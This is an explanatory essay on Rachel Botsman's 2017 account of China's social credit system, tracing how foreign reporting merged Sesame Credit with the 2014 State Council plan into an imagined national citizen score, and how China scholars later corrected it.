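# Rachel Botsman's 2017 account of China's social credit system and its critics

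## China's plan and the first foreign reports, 2014 to 2016

China's social credit system is a collection of government policies for recording whether companies, officials and individuals meet their obligations, and for rewarding or punishing them accordingly. Many people outside China instead picture a citizen score, a single national number for each person that rises with good conduct and falls with bad. Rachel Botsman, a writer and researcher on trust and technology, wrote about the subject in the magazine Wired in October 2017, under the headline "Big data meets Big Brother as China moves to rate its citizens", and in her book *Who Can You Trust?* the same year. By then foreign reporters had been describing a citizen score for more than two years. They relied on a long government plan and a payment company's new scoring scheme, and often read the plan as a description of the scheme.

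### The Planning Outline of 2014

Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, traces the idea to research that began before the plan, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in the late 1990s, and its first high-level political mention to a Party congress in 2002. The problem at that stage was commercial, with widespread fraud, counterfeit goods and unpaid debts. Scandals continued, including one in 2008 in which melamine in infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital. Planners took from foreign credit bureaus the principle that a central record of past behaviour helps predict future risk. By the early 2010s they had extended it from the market to government, the courts and society at large.

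Those became the four areas of the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued on 14 June 2014. Under government affairs, officials were to honour their public commitments, and departments were to keep honesty files on civil servants. The section on commerce is the longest and ranges from mine safety, food and tax to public tenders, advertising and trade fairs. The section on society covers hospitals, welfare fraud, plagiarism, sports clubs, private individuals and the internet. The section on the courts deals with the credibility of judges, prosecutors and police at least as much as with the people who ignore them. Xinhua's *China outlines its first social credit system* (2014) reported the plan in English two weeks later.

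The State Council's goals for 2020 were basic laws and standards for credit, records covering the whole of society, proper supervision of those records, a working market in credit services, and rewards and punishments in full operation. Departments record violations in their own fields and share them with other departments and regions, which consider them when granting licences, contracts or subsidies. Each sector was also to set up a blacklist, an official list of people or companies that face punishment for a specific kind of violation. The aim was that "those breaking trust meet with difficulty at every step". Yin (2014), in *Credit Will Speak*, told readers of the official weekly Beijing Review that a platform pooling business, tax, social security and traffic records would be ready by the end of 2017.

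Jeremy Daum, a lawyer who translates Chinese legislation, pointed out in a debate on the site of the European University Institute (EUI) that neither the Planning Outline nor any other high-level authority on social credit mentions a citizen score. Still, foreign readers had reason to fear one. The State Council wanted credit records for every individual in the country. It also wanted somebody (the text is vague about who) to evaluate what internet users did online, "record their credit rank", and blacklist people for spreading rumours online.

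The English translation added a small error. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and media, published the translation on his blog, and it now carries a notice that nobody has edited or double-checked it. In one passage, the authorities record a "credit ranking" for lawyers, teachers, journalists and many other occupations. The Chinese original mentions only credit records for these occupations, though it does include grades for internet users. The error matters because keeping a file on everyone is very different from giving everyone a grade.

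### The courts' blacklist, the credit trials and local scores

Later accounts ran together three kinds of scheme that had different owners and did different jobs.

The Supreme People's Court started its blacklist in 2013, a year before the Planning Outline, with roughly 32,000 names. It covers judgment defaulters, meaning people and companies that have not obeyed a court order, usually to pay a debt, even though a court has found them able to. Chinese courts had long struggled to enforce their judgments, which Knight counts among the main reasons the social credit system grew beyond finance. From 2013, government bodies signed agreements to punish blacklisted parties in areas unrelated to the original offence. The blacklist does not use points, and each name is added through a particular court case.

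The central bank, the People's Bank of China, oversaw the credit-reporting trials, which were about lending. It ran the country's only official credit registry, which in 2014 served about 300 million people, under a quarter of the population. In 2015 it let eight companies, including Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial and the internet company Tencent, try out their own personal credit reporting. It later refused to license any of them.

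Local scores are points schemes that one city or village runs under its own rules, and they come closest to what foreigners had in mind. Suining County in Jiangsu province launched one in 2010, which Denyer (2016) described in the Washington Post article *China’s plan to organize its society relies on ‘big data’*. Residents could hold up to 1,000 points. They lost 20 for a minor traffic violation, 50 for drunk driving, bribery, neglecting elderly relatives or causing a disturbance that blocked a government office, and 100 for falsely accusing someone online. The county graded people from A to D. It gave A-grade residents preferential treatment in promotions and applications to join the Party, and denied D-grade residents official support and jobs.

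The scheme was unpopular with residents. Some said online that citizens should be grading officials instead, and others compared it to the "good citizen cards" of the Japanese occupation. The county told state media that it had dropped the grades, though it went on recording scores. So one county government in China did score its citizens, partly on political behaviour, four years before the Planning Outline. Other places set up their own schemes after 2014, and the researcher Shazeda Ahmed told China Digital Times of public pilots in more than thirty cities. Beijing began restricting these schemes in 2019.

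### Sesame Credit

Sesame Credit, Ant's entry in the central bank's trials, was the easiest of these schemes for foreigners to look at. Ant launched it on 28 January 2015 inside its payment app, Alipay. It was opt-in and gave each user a score between 350 and 950.

In October 2015 a Quartz reporter opened the tab in the app and found a score of 588, which Sesame politely labelled "middle-level credit". By then 36 million people had joined. An Ant spokeswoman told Quartz what went into the number:

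- purchases through Alipay, counted by frequency and price, whatever the goods were;
- personal information such as job and household registration, with points for filling it in and, she said, none for having a better job or address;
- whether the user paid bills on time, which seemed to matter most;
- whether the user paid credit cards on time;
- how many friends had joined.

She said friends' own scores made no difference. But Global Voices, working from what it called Sesame's official explanation, listed the credit scores of a user's connections among the inputs. Ant kept the formula secret, so both accounts are hard to check. The reporter's own comparison is more informative. A friend who earned about 4,000 yuan a month had 655 points, apparently because she spent 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month shopping through Alipay. Quartz concluded that Sesame worked more like a loyalty programme than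 a credit rating.

The rewards fit that reading. The reporter's 588 points bought a five-day membership of a dating app. At 600 there was a 100-yuan bonus on hotel bookings, at 650 car rental without a deposit or the chance to apply for a loan, and at 750, by Quartz's account, a visa to Luxembourg. A low score meant going without the perks. DigiChina's *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems* says outright that it led to no sanctions. It did not even settle who got credit from Ant: LittleSis' *Sesame Credit* page carries a Financial Times article of December 2018 in which Yuan Yang reported that Ant had never used the score for lending decisions. (That sits awkwardly with the loan offer at 650 points. Perhaps other lenders made the decisions.)

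A remark by Sesame's technology director did more than all of this to shape the company's reputation. The director said that someone who played video games for hours "would be considered an idle person", whereas someone who often bought diapers was probably a parent and so more responsible. Sesame later denied that what people bought affected their scores at all. It was understandable that readers abroad believed an executive about the company's own product. But the director was describing how Sesame judged its customers' creditworthiness, and foreign articles presented this as part of a government plan to score everyone.

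Ant told Quartz that Sesame operated independently of the state's system. The reporter searched for two Sesame users on Credit China, the government's new public website for credit records, and found neither, but this is weak evidence because every entry Quartz opened on the site was empty. Ant did work with the Supreme People's Court, and Sesame began taking points off people who defaulted on court fines. Creemers thought political scoring by Alibaba was unlikely because the government likes people to shop. He worried that officials could easily get the data whenever they wanted it, even without a score.

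### How the citizen score took shape abroad

One account of the citizen score's origin credits Dutch press reports and a 2015 blog post by Rick Falkvinge, a privacy activist who founded Sweden's Pirate Party. The evidence supports the Dutch part fairly well. By 5 May 2015, users of the forum MetaFilter were discussing a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant about a score for each of China's 1.3 billion citizens, in a thread titled *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015). One user called it "gamified totalitarianism". De Volkskrant had interviewed Creemers, and Techdirt's *The Great Database of China* quotes a passage in which he imagined people rating their doctors and professors. An earlier report may exist, but this one predates Falkvinge's post by months.

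Falkvinge also had a predecessor in Sweden. Lagerkvist (2015), a professor of Chinese, warned in July in *Wrong values?* that the wrong opinions might stop a Chinese person from using a credit card. Falkvinge's post, *In China, Your Credit Score Is Now Affected By Your Political Opinions* (2015), followed in October. He wrote that China had "just introduced a universal credit score" between 350 and 950, and that people's political opinions and those of their friends affected it. The Daily Dot also reported the political claim, but took it from a Swedish news site, Kit, and quoted Falkvinge for comment. It is unclear whether Falkvinge also got it from Kit. In *China is breeding its population to select for governmental obedience*, he later claimed only to have been "one of the first" to write about the subject, which seems about right.

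Falkvinge's post mattered because Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) seems to have read it. In early October 2015 Stanley wrote that China was building "the ultimate tool of social control". He reported that everybody had a score from 350 to 950, and that posting political opinions without prior permission would lower it, as would having friends who did the same. His wording is very close to Falkvinge's. Stanley added that the scheme was voluntary for now and that the government had announced it would be mandatory by 2020.

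This account combines details from two sources. The range of 350 to 950, the visas and the interest in shopping come from Sesame. The 2020 date and the coverage of the whole population come from the State Council's Planning Outline, where they apply to records and to the mechanisms of reward and punishment. Combining Sesame's score with the State Council's timetable produces a compulsory national score, which neither Ant nor the State Council had announced. Nothing Ant disclosed about Sesame supports the political penalties.

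Stanley had doubts within days. In an update of 8 October he wrote that people were questioning his source's accuracy, that he wished he had been "more explicit" in his caution, and that he hoped for reporting by journalists who knew China first-hand. He did not withdraw the claims, and he still thought the Chinese schemes sounded "plenty bad". Meanwhile, Techdirt's *China Looks To Quell Dissent With 'Citizen Scores'* and The Week's *China's tyrannical new 'credit score' is a warning to America* repeated the original version. Quartz answered the ACLU that same month that Sesame had little to do with the government's plans, "at least for now".

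The reporting Stanley had asked for arrived in November and repeated the claim that citizens would get a score. In *China prepares to rank its citizens on ‘social credit’*, the Los Angeles Times' Beijing bureau wrote that the authorities would rate all 1.3 billion citizens by 2020, with no opt-out, on things like unpaid bills, plagiarism, traffic offences and birth-control rules. The Planning Outline covers all those subjects, but the newspaper added the idea of rating people on them rather than just recording them. It also added the statement that the authorities envisaged folding company scores like Alibaba's into a "Social Credit Score", and cited no official or document for it. Its comparison with the dang'an, the secret personnel files that work units used to keep on urban residents, is closer to what the State Council had described. The Conversation also said every citizen would have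 a score by 2020 and repeated the remark about video games, and Fortune (2015) reprinted the piece on 30 November.

Denyer's October 2016 article in the Washington Post is the most careful of these reports and probably the most vivid. He opened by asking readers to imagine a government that watches everything they do and "awards you a single score", and said this "could be China by 2020". Further down, he wrote that the government had not explained how it would compile or weight any scores. The penalties he listed, such as bans on first-class air travel, soft-sleeper trains and the better hotels, were real, but Chinese authorities attached penalties of this kind to blacklists. A reader who had just read about the single score would naturally assume that a low score triggered them.

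Denyer also interviewed Creemers, as de Volkskrant, Quartz and the Los Angeles Times had done before him. Much of what the outside world knew about the plan in these years came from Creemers's translations and interviews, and he was more doubtful than the headline writers were. He told Denyer that getting to an actual score for 1.3 billion people "would be a huge challenge", politically as well as technically.

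## What Botsman claimed in 2017 and who repeated it

Wired published Botsman's article on 21 October 2017, when foreign media had already been covering the citizen score for some time. She added a theory of trust that made China's system look like the future for every country. The article was part of her book *Who Can You Trust?*, according to Business Insider's *China has started ranking citizens with a creepy 'social credit' system*, so the book's chapter on China presumably makes much the same case. The reviewers, journalists and scholars who quoted her are second-hand sources for what she wrote, but they agree on the main points.

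### A rating for every citizen

Botsman wrote that the Chinese government was developing a system "to rate the trustworthiness of its 1.3 billion citizens", in a passage quoted by the opinion website UnHerd. She said that taking part was voluntary for the moment, but that by 2020 the state would rate everyone, "whether they like it or not". Walker quotes that phrase from the book in a review, in *Look into their eyes*. Botsman also said that teachers, scientists, doctors, charity workers, officials, members of the judiciary and even sports figures would face special scrutiny.

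That list looks a lot like the occupations in the mistranslated passage of the Planning Outline. If Botsman worked from the English translation, she would have read that the state meant to rank people in these occupations.

She also wrote that the government had licensed eight private companies to devise the scoring systems. In fact, the central bank had only let them run trials. Her list of inputs seems to come mostly from one of the eight, Ant. It included financial records, whether a person's contact details could be verified, what they bought, and whom they knew online. *The Chinese Social Credit System*, a Modern Law Review article by Mac Síthigh and Siems, gives nearly the same categories for Ant's Sesame Credit. Walker's summary of her book also lists comments posted on internet forums and health data from devices like Fitbits.

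Botsman's most alarming claims were political, and they had the least evidence behind them. She wrote that dissenting posts, or links mentioning Tiananmen Square, "could directly hurt a citizen's rating". She was more definite that friends' negative comments would lower a person's own score. Falkvinge and the ACLU's Stanley had said much the same in 2015, with as little evidence.

The penalties Botsman described had a better basis. She wrote that people with low ratings would have slower internet, restricted access to restaurants, nightclubs and golf courses, and no right to travel freely abroad. Their ratings would also affect their ability to rent a home, buy insurance, borrow money, claim social security or find work. UnHerd says she based this on Chinese government documents, and she quoted one of them on limiting spending in holiday areas. But these restrictions, like the penalties in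 Denyer's article, were part of blacklists.

Botsman also included a more favourable view. Mac Síthigh and Siems cite her article for a Shanghai blogger's opinion that Sesame might give people more control over the consequences of their actions than they had before. They also quote her darker images, such as Orwell's *1984* meeting Pavlov's dogs.

### Who decides whom to trust

Botsman used China as one example in a longer argument about trust, which she defines as "a confident relationship with the unknown". Trust in this sense lets people go ahead when they can't be sure of the outcome. In *The trust shift*, an interview with Peter for the University of Sydney Business School, she said that trust used to flow upwards to experts, regulators and chief executives, and was now flowing sideways. She compared it to energy, which changes form without disappearing. On this view, people who say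 they don't trust bankers but happily stay in a stranger's flat have moved their trust elsewhere.

The American Spectator's *A Chinese Social Media Credit System for Us All*, a review of the book, summarises its history of trust. People in small communities trusted those they knew. Industrial societies relied on "institutional trust" in organisations with a boss who could answer for mistakes. Online platforms brought "distributed trust", spread among large numbers of strangers. Botsman complains that distributed trust keeps leading back to centralised power, with Facebook, Amazon and Alibaba as her main examples.

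Strangers need information about each other, and whoever collects it gains power over the people it describes. Botsman had once been hopeful about collecting it. In *What's Mine Is Yours*, which she wrote with Roo Rogers in 2010, she expected some network to pool a person's reputation across many sharing services. She later promoted a "reputation dashboard" that might, for example, let a well-reviewed Airbnb guest pay a smaller deposit on a flat.

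By the time of her podcast interview with Mason, *Trust Shift w/ Rachel Botsman*, Botsman thought she had been "very naïve". Companies did not want to hand over the data, and she had not thought hard enough about forgiveness, since a record that carries someone's good reputation from place to place also carries their mistakes. She still saw value in such a record if people owned and controlled their own data. She understood China's system as a reputation dashboard that belonged to the government.

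Botsman warned Wired's readers, "Today China, tomorrow a place near you". She told Peter that this was "inevitable", although she did not expect Western governments to run such a system. She thought Facebook, Google, Microsoft or Apple might. Her best evidence was Trooly, a company that crawled the web to build profiles of people's traits. Its founder had meant people to use their profiles to get better terms on loans, and perhaps had not realised how much companies would want the profiles. When Trooly profiled Botsman, she was astonished by how deep it could go.

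This part of Botsman's argument depends less on China than it seems to, because Trooly could have profiled her just as thoroughly if China had never planned a social credit system. The argument wasn't new either. Fortune had already paired "Big Data and Big Brother" in a 2015 article, which described China's methods as surprisingly similar to those of American lenders looking for customers without a credit history.

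UnHerd's writer thought the warning was fair but the comparison was too generous to China. They argued that the Chinese system was fundamentally different because it was centralised, would soon be compulsory, and combined unpaid debts, unpopular opinions and the wrong friends into one score. This would be a good objection if Botsman had been right about the compulsory single score, but she was not.

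Botsman offered modest remedies. According to Walker, she ends the book by suggesting a "trust pause", a cooling-off period before people give their trust away. She told Mason that she hoped people would blame institutions less and look harder at what they themselves agreed to.

### What she told interviewers

In a radio interview with The World on 10 November 2017, *What's your citizen trust score*, Botsman guessed that English speakers would call the government score a "National Trust Score". She said buying work shoes or nappies might raise it, and buying lots of video games might lower it. The nappies and games were the Sesame technology director's examples, which Botsman used to explain a government score. She added, without giving a source, that a person's transgressions would stay on a permanent record and could affect their grandchildren.

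Botsman told The World that the China chapter was among the hardest to write because it was so easy to take "a Western lens". Chinese people she interviewed did not necessarily mind the system. Many of them had no credit history, and they said their grandparents' generation had known the Party kept a file on them but never learned what was in it. A digital version at least seemed more transparent. Botsman told Peter that this had made her think her first attempt at the chapter was "completely wrong". Mac Síthigh and Siems point to two empirical studies that also found approval in China, though they doubt that respondents felt free to answer openly.

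Botsman worried a good deal about judging the score fairly, but she seems to have worried less about whether it existed.

Botsman came closest to a correction in her interview with Mason, which took place before May 2018, since she described the EU's new data protection rules as still "coming in". She said the Chinese government had at first licensed companies like Tencent and Alibaba to do the scoring but had "now banned" this. That should have changed the rest of her account more than it did, because without the companies it was no longer clear how anyone's shopping or friendships would get into a state score. She still used the examples of nappies and games, and wondered whether the next step would be to judge how people behaved inside a game. She also still said that each citizen's score would be "absolutely mandatory" by 2020.

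She also told both Mason and Peter that China had barred more than six million people from flying because their trust scores were too low. The bans and the number were real, but the bans came from blacklists, not scores, so she had repeated the confusion of the earlier foreign reports.

Her moral objection holds despite the confusion. She found it disturbing that the punishment did not fit the crime, since someone could be denied a plane ticket or a school place for a lapse in another part of life. Kuo (2024) makes a similar complaint about the blacklists in *Social Credit System in China*, a paper from the law faculty at Goethe University Frankfurt. Kuo quotes an official slogan that people who are dishonest in one area face restrictions everywhere.

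By October 2018 Botsman sounded more sympathetic to the Chinese government. That month she appeared in *China's Social Credit System* (Garcia, 2018), an episode of The Indicator, a podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR. She appeared again on 31 October in an NPR radio segment, *China Tests A 'Social Credit Score'* (Vanek Smith and Garcia, 2018). On the podcast she said China had "a trust deficit" that was holding back its economy, and that it was too easy for Westerners to call the system Orwellian when counterfeit goods and food scandals were so common. She said it was unclear what data the companies were sharing with the government. This time she attributed the nappies example to Sesame.

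But she still described "a social citizen score" covering all areas of people's lives, and Vanek Smith and Garcia told listeners that everyone in China would have one by 2020. They also reported, correctly, that the nationwide blacklist already in force penalised people who had not paid their debts.

None of the writers who cited Botsman after 2018 mentions that she later revised or defended her account. That is weak evidence that she never did, because they were writing about China and had little reason to follow what she said next.

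### Journalists and the vice president

Business Insider shows most clearly how Botsman's predictions spread. In *China Social Credit System, Punishments and Rewards Explained*, Ma (2018) wrote in April that the state was setting up a vast system to rank its whole population. The slideshow version relies on Botsman for its claims about slower internet, exclusion from expensive private schools, the effect of fraud on a person's score, and faster travel applications for people with good scores. It cautions that the mechanics of the internet penalty "aren't clear yet" and that the school ban might not be in force.

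The format made the caution easy to miss. Each penalty had its own slide in a list of ways the Chinese authorities "can punish you", and the list mixed Botsman's forecasts with things that had already happened, such as the authorities barring 17 people from further study for refusing military service. Readers who skimmed the headings could not have told which penalties were forecasts.

The American Spectator's reviewer repeated the claim that every citizen would get a score, and applied the warning to the United States, where Congress had just renewed a foreign surveillance law and most people distrusted the government. The reviewer also described a national file of financial transactions that officials could search by fingerprint, and said most residents of large Chinese cities belonged to Facebook, which China blocks. It is hard to tell how much of this came from Botsman's book, and it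 would be unfair to blame her for all of it.

These writers named Botsman, so their use of her account is documented, but the most prominent speech on the subject did not name her. On 4 October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that by 2020 China's rulers aimed to have an "Orwellian system" for controlling nearly every part of human life, "the so-called 'social credit score'" (Pence 2018, *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, published by the University of Southern California). The Tibet Post's *US Vice President warns world about China's true nature, bravely raises Tibet* also includes the passage. Jeremy Daum, a lawyer who translates Chinese legislation, noted in *Social credit overview* (Daum 2018) that Pence had listed social credit as a human rights violation alongside censorship, religious persecution and the mass detentions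 in Xinjiang.

Pence's description is close to Botsman's, and she may have influenced his speech, but there is no evidence that she did. He quoted what he called the programme's "official blueprint" and did not name her in that passage. The Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post had both described such a score before she did, and Pence's speechwriters were at least as likely to have read their accounts as hers.

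### Scholars and Wikipedia

Academic writers used Botsman's article both as a source on China and as an example of Western opinion. The lawyers Mac Síthigh and Siems did both in 2019. They cited it, with two other works, for the "rumours" about what went into Sesame scores, such as playing too many video games or changing address often. Later they quoted it among typical Western reactions, next to headlines about digital totalitarianism. They called the usual press picture of one comprehensive rating for all Chinese citizens misleading, but thought a score for each citizen might still come once the system was complete.

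Devereaux and Peng's *Give us a little social credit* (Journal of Institutional Economics, 2020) lists both Botsman's Wired article and her book in its references. It also lists Ma's Business Insider article, which drew on Botsman, so the Wired and Business Insider articles are not independent sources. The abstract describes ratings that would put trustworthiness, criminal tendencies and group loyalty "onto a single scale". That fits Botsman's account, but Devereaux and Peng also cite Creemers and the State Council's own documents, and could have reached the description without her.

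Seven years after Botsman's Wired article came out, Kuo instead used it as evidence of how foreigners had imagined the system. It is her first example of people presenting social credit as an "omnipresent AI-based governance system."

In 2026, Wikipedia's editors still cited *Who Can You Trust?* in their article on the social credit system, for the government's stated aims and for the companies in the 2015 trials. In the same article, they described the unified score as a widespread misconception.

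## How China scholars answered, 2017 to 2023

Doubts about the citizen score were in print before Botsman's article. In August 2017 TechNode, a news site about Chinese technology, asked in a headline whether social credit was an "AI-driven panopticon or fragmented foundation for a sincerity culture", though it still wrote in its summary that the government meant to rate every citizen. Over the next two years, people who worked with the Chinese documents gave fuller answers, mainly Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, his colleague Jamie Horsley, and Rogier Creemers, who had been a source for many of the early reporters.

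Horsley's 2018 article and Daum's 2019 essay complain about Western coverage in general and do not mention Botsman, and Creemers complained about "many journalists" rather than Botsman in particular. In a 2018 interview, China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?*, Daum did single out a Wired article about a three-digit score, but he probably meant one that Mara Hvistendahl wrote two months after Botsman's. Mac Síthigh and Siems and, later, Kuo name Botsman but don't argue with her at length. The general criticism therefore applies to her only where she made the claims in question, but she made most of them.

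### One score or many lists

By the end of 2017 Shanghai, Hebei, Hubei and Zhejiang all had general regulations on social credit. Daum compared them in a series of blog posts, which China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China’s Social Credit System* (2018) quotes at length. Each regulation defines social credit information as anything that helps show whether a person or organisation complies with laws, regulations and contracts. Daum thought this definition mattered a great deal, though he granted that it might look like "an empty bit of legalese". In his view, it meant that credit in practice concerned duties people already had, whatever the Planning Outline said about moral education. Departments would share their records and publish many of them, but he saw no reason to expect a unified score, "mainly because that wouldn't be terribly useful to anyone".

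That remark is probably the best argument against the citizen score. A food inspector wants to know whether a company has sold tainted food, and a score that also counted its director's traffic fines would make that harder to see. Horsley made a similar argument in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, writing that officials would struggle to design a combined score useful for regulation because the blacklists apply such different standards.

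The four regulations also forbid anyone to collect a person's religion, genetic data, fingerprints, blood type or medical history as credit information. The Fitbit data in Walker's summary of Botsman's book therefore seems an unlikely input. The state could still have such data, and China Digital Times pointed out that officials in Xinjiang were reportedly gathering it for other purposes.

Creemers came to much the same view from the national documents. In the abstract of his full paper of May 2018, he called social credit "an ecosystem of initiatives broadly sharing a similar underlying logic". In *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems—So Far* (2018), he explained that this logic is to make people and businesses behave better by attaching consequences to what they do. He counted more than a dozen national blacklists, none of which used points. The courts' list had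 the widest effects, with over 40 government departments and other organisations taking part, while a list for misconduct on trains, for example, mainly affected train travel. *Multiple Social Credit Systems in China* (2019) went further, arguing that China had four main types of social credit system, each with its own assumptions and ways of working. At the end of 2020, in *How Orwellian Is Chinas Social Credit System?*, Creemers still thought the reality had "always been more prosaic" than its reputation.

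The critics were less united on local scores. Daum told China Law & Policy that a bad score had no consequences in any of the local schemes, and that a good one brought small favours, such as a free lawn-mowing or a bigger share of a village's farming profits. But Creemers had written six months earlier that in Rongcheng, a pilot city in Shandong, people who broke the rules could lose government jobs and the right to bid for government contracts. Daum seems to have overstated his case. His later claim is easier to defend. In *Untrustworthy* (2019), he wrote that the penalties in these schemes were trivial compared with those the law already imposed for the same conduct, such as criminal punishment for drunk driving.

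Rongcheng's scheme was also less impressive in practice than in foreign reports. The journalist Tom Hancock wrote in January 2018 that almost nobody in the urban part of the city had heard of it, and that the villages ran an "ultra low-tech rating system".

Horsley also disputed that the system held data on every citizen. She wrote that adults were unlikely to be in it unless they ran a business, had a loan or a credit card, had broken the law or had defaulted on a judgment. This correction is weaker than it sounds, because a great many adults meet at least one of those conditions and the State Council wanted records on everybody.

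### The companies' part in it

By the middle of 2017, months before Botsman's article came out, the central bank had decided not to license any of the eight companies in its trials. Daum told China Law & Policy that the bank refused because a company that judged people by how they used its own products had a conflict of interest, and because the results did not predict well whether people would repay their debts.

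Publishers usually need months to turn a manuscript into a book, so Botsman may have finished her chapter before the central bank decided whether to license the companies. Wired's editors had a better chance of noticing that the companies she called licensed had no licenses.

In 2018 the central bank licensed a new national agency, Baihang Credit, and made all eight companies shareholders. Daum, who admitted to being "a little shaky" on the details, thought the eight would share a database of online lending, and that each could combine it with its own data to produce its own scores. Ant would not have to show Tencent what its customers bought. The same person could therefore have quite different scores from Ant and Tencent, which is hard to reconcile with a single national score.

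Horsley added that Baihang would pass lending data to the central bank, and that this data, unlike any scores Baihang might sell, belonged to the official system. Private companies would therefore give the state information about loans. Creemers called the idea that Sesame was a blueprint for the government's system "speculative", and Daum said that Sesame was "not a pilot for a government scheme".

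### How much of it was automatic

Wired's headline promised "big data", and many foreign reports added artificial intelligence and facial recognition. But *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of the social effects of artificial intelligence, reports that neither technology was part of the data officials evaluated, and that the state and private companies exchanged information only patchily, under limited agreements.

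Creemers found that a few local trials collected some information with facial recognition cameras, but most of the rest came from digitised government records. Officials based their decisions on what people had already done, not on predictions of what they might do. He could document only one, modest automated function. Departments kept lists of people and companies whose misconduct was not serious enough for a blacklist, and a central system flagged any name that appeared three or more times.

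Creemers concluded that social credit was "a relatively crude tool", though he allowed that it might not stay that way. Kevin Werbach, an American scholar of technology policy, agreed that the usual Western picture was "decidedly incomplete", but called the system the world's most advanced prototype of "algorithmic regulation". The disagreement is partly about words. Putting a debtor's name in a shared database doesn't require artificial intelligence, and once the name is there, dozens of agencies can act on it without looking at the case again. Werbach's label fits that arrangement well enough, but not a machine that monitors people and calculates their trustworthiness, which is what most readers of the foreign reports would have imagined.

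### How the mistakes arose

Some of the confusion came from translation. Horsley noted that English speakers often translate *zhengxin*, the Chinese term for credit reporting, as "credit scoring". The central bank's standard report on a borrower lists debts and other obligations but gives no score, although its credit centre offers scores as a separate product. China also gives every company an identity number for things like registration and tax. Its name, "unified social credit code", makes it sound like a rating.

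Foreign readers also took official slogans for working rules. Taken literally, the slogan that Kuo quotes means that dishonesty in one area leads to restrictions everywhere. In practice, each blacklist had its own rules, and its penalties came from particular agreements between agencies. Knight found that the Party's vision for social credit often clashed with what officials managed to carry out, which is a reason to be careful with Chinese policy documents generally. But it would be unfair to blame only foreigners, because the government constantly repeated its slogans to make people believe them.

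Sesame's own marketing also made the scheme sound sinister. Daum recalled that Sesame "made a lot of statements early on" about being able to tell who was trustworthy. Lucy Peng, Ant's chief executive, said that thanks to Sesame "the bad people in society don't have a place to go". Yet the scheme's main benefits were things like hiring a car without a deposit.

Foreign writers, including Botsman, treated the technology director's illustration about video games and nappies as a working rule. Creemers pointed out that Sesame's managers had contradicted one another. The company's later denial also deserves some suspicion, because it had its reputation to protect. But even if the director's account was accurate, it was not evidence of how the state would judge people who had never chosen to join Sesame's scheme.

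Wired returned to the subject twice in 2019. Black Dot Research, a fact-checking site in Singapore, dates Nicole Kobie's *The complicated truth about China's social credit system* to January and quotes her as writing that China's system extended the idea of a credit check to "all aspects of life". In July Louise Matsakis followed with the more bluntly titled *How the West Got China's Social Credit System Wrong*. She also worked on a radio version for The World, in which Emmanouilidou and Matsakis (2019) told listeners that much of the Western media's story had been "outright false".

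Wired and The World had carried Botsman's version in 2017. When The World introduced the new report, it blamed the Western media and did not mention its own interview with her. The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers*, a podcast about China, later described Matsakis as one of the first people to point out that the story didn't match the facts. That is generous, since Daum, Creemers and Horsley had all done so by the end of 2018, but she probably reached many more readers.

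### Rules that can be put to political use

The critics' case was weaker on what social credit might become. The Planning Outline was broad and vague, and in 2014 nobody outside the government could have known which of its goals officials would act on. When Daum reduced it to its action items, the list still ran to 11 pages. A journalist who expected the worst from such a document was making a defensible guess about an authoritarian government.

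Samantha Hoffman, a researcher on the Chinese state, argued that apolitical rules can be put to political use. For example, the effects of a list of people who disobey court orders depend on what the courts order and whom the authorities prosecute. Creemers told MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, that social credit acted as "an amplifier on existing laws and regulations" (*The social credit system*). If some of those laws are repressive, social credit makes the repression worse.

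Daum accepted that "better enforcement of bad laws is a problem," as he told China Law & Policy, and he said that China's limits on speech went beyond anything he could tolerate. He also noted that any agency wanting to enforce a penalty could ask a court for an order, so the category of judgment defaulter was already wide. He feared that the government would extend the courts' heavy penalties to other kinds of violation until it had created a class of outlaws, though he did not think this was happening in 2018.

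Chenchen Zhang, a political scientist at Queen's University Belfast, made this point more strongly in *Social Credit in China*, an interview with CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. Other governments also name and shame, as the US Department of Labor does when it publishes the names of companies that break labour law. But in China the police can arrest someone for protesting about working conditions or for a post on social media, and a blacklist adds to what that person already suffers. Zhang also observed that smaller and less prominent cities tended to have more aggressive scoring schemes, often because they wanted to become better known. Daum's favourite example of a harmless score was a voluntary app in Shanghai, which has an unusually clear local law. That example may therefore have made the schemes as a whole look milder than they were.

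In response to the political worry, Creemers and Daum argued that the Chinese state already had much harsher tools. Xinjiang is their main example. In *The Global Age of Algorithm*, Loubere and Brehm (2018) relay the historian James Millward's account of how the authorities there combine data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and medical examinations, and grade residents as safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. The authorities often send people they consider a threat to re-education centres. This grading is much closer to the political rating Botsman described than anything in the social credit documents, but it operated in one region, outside the social credit system.

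Creemers wrote that the system was "not primarily 'political'". That may well be right about its purpose, and it is a good answer to the claim that Beijing built social credit to crush dissent. But it offers little reassurance about how local officials would use the system. At least ten local governments wrote penalties for petitioners and protesters into their schemes, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research brief from SCCEI at Stanford.

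Daum worried more about one national rule than about the scores. It required companies that run online group chats to give users credit levels and provide services according to level. The rule did not define credit, and no court or agency had to find that a user had done anything wrong. A company would lose little by restricting too many people but could get into serious trouble for restricting too few. Daum called this "very new and very dangerous" and thought it was the closest social credit came to the nightmare described in the foreign press. Of anything in these sources, it also comes closest to Botsman's prediction that people with low ratings would have slower internet, though each company would set its own levels, with no national score behind them.

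The scholars who corrected the rest of Botsman's account also supported her objection to penalties that do not fit the offence. Creemers explained that blacklisting is deliberately disproportionate, because it adds to any punishment the law already provides. Daum thought the limits on luxury spending looked vindictive because they had so little to do with the original offence. Horsley described a man whose bank refused him a credit card because nobody had told it he was off the blacklist, and a student who wrongly lost a university place over his father's unpaid loan.

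### China as a special case

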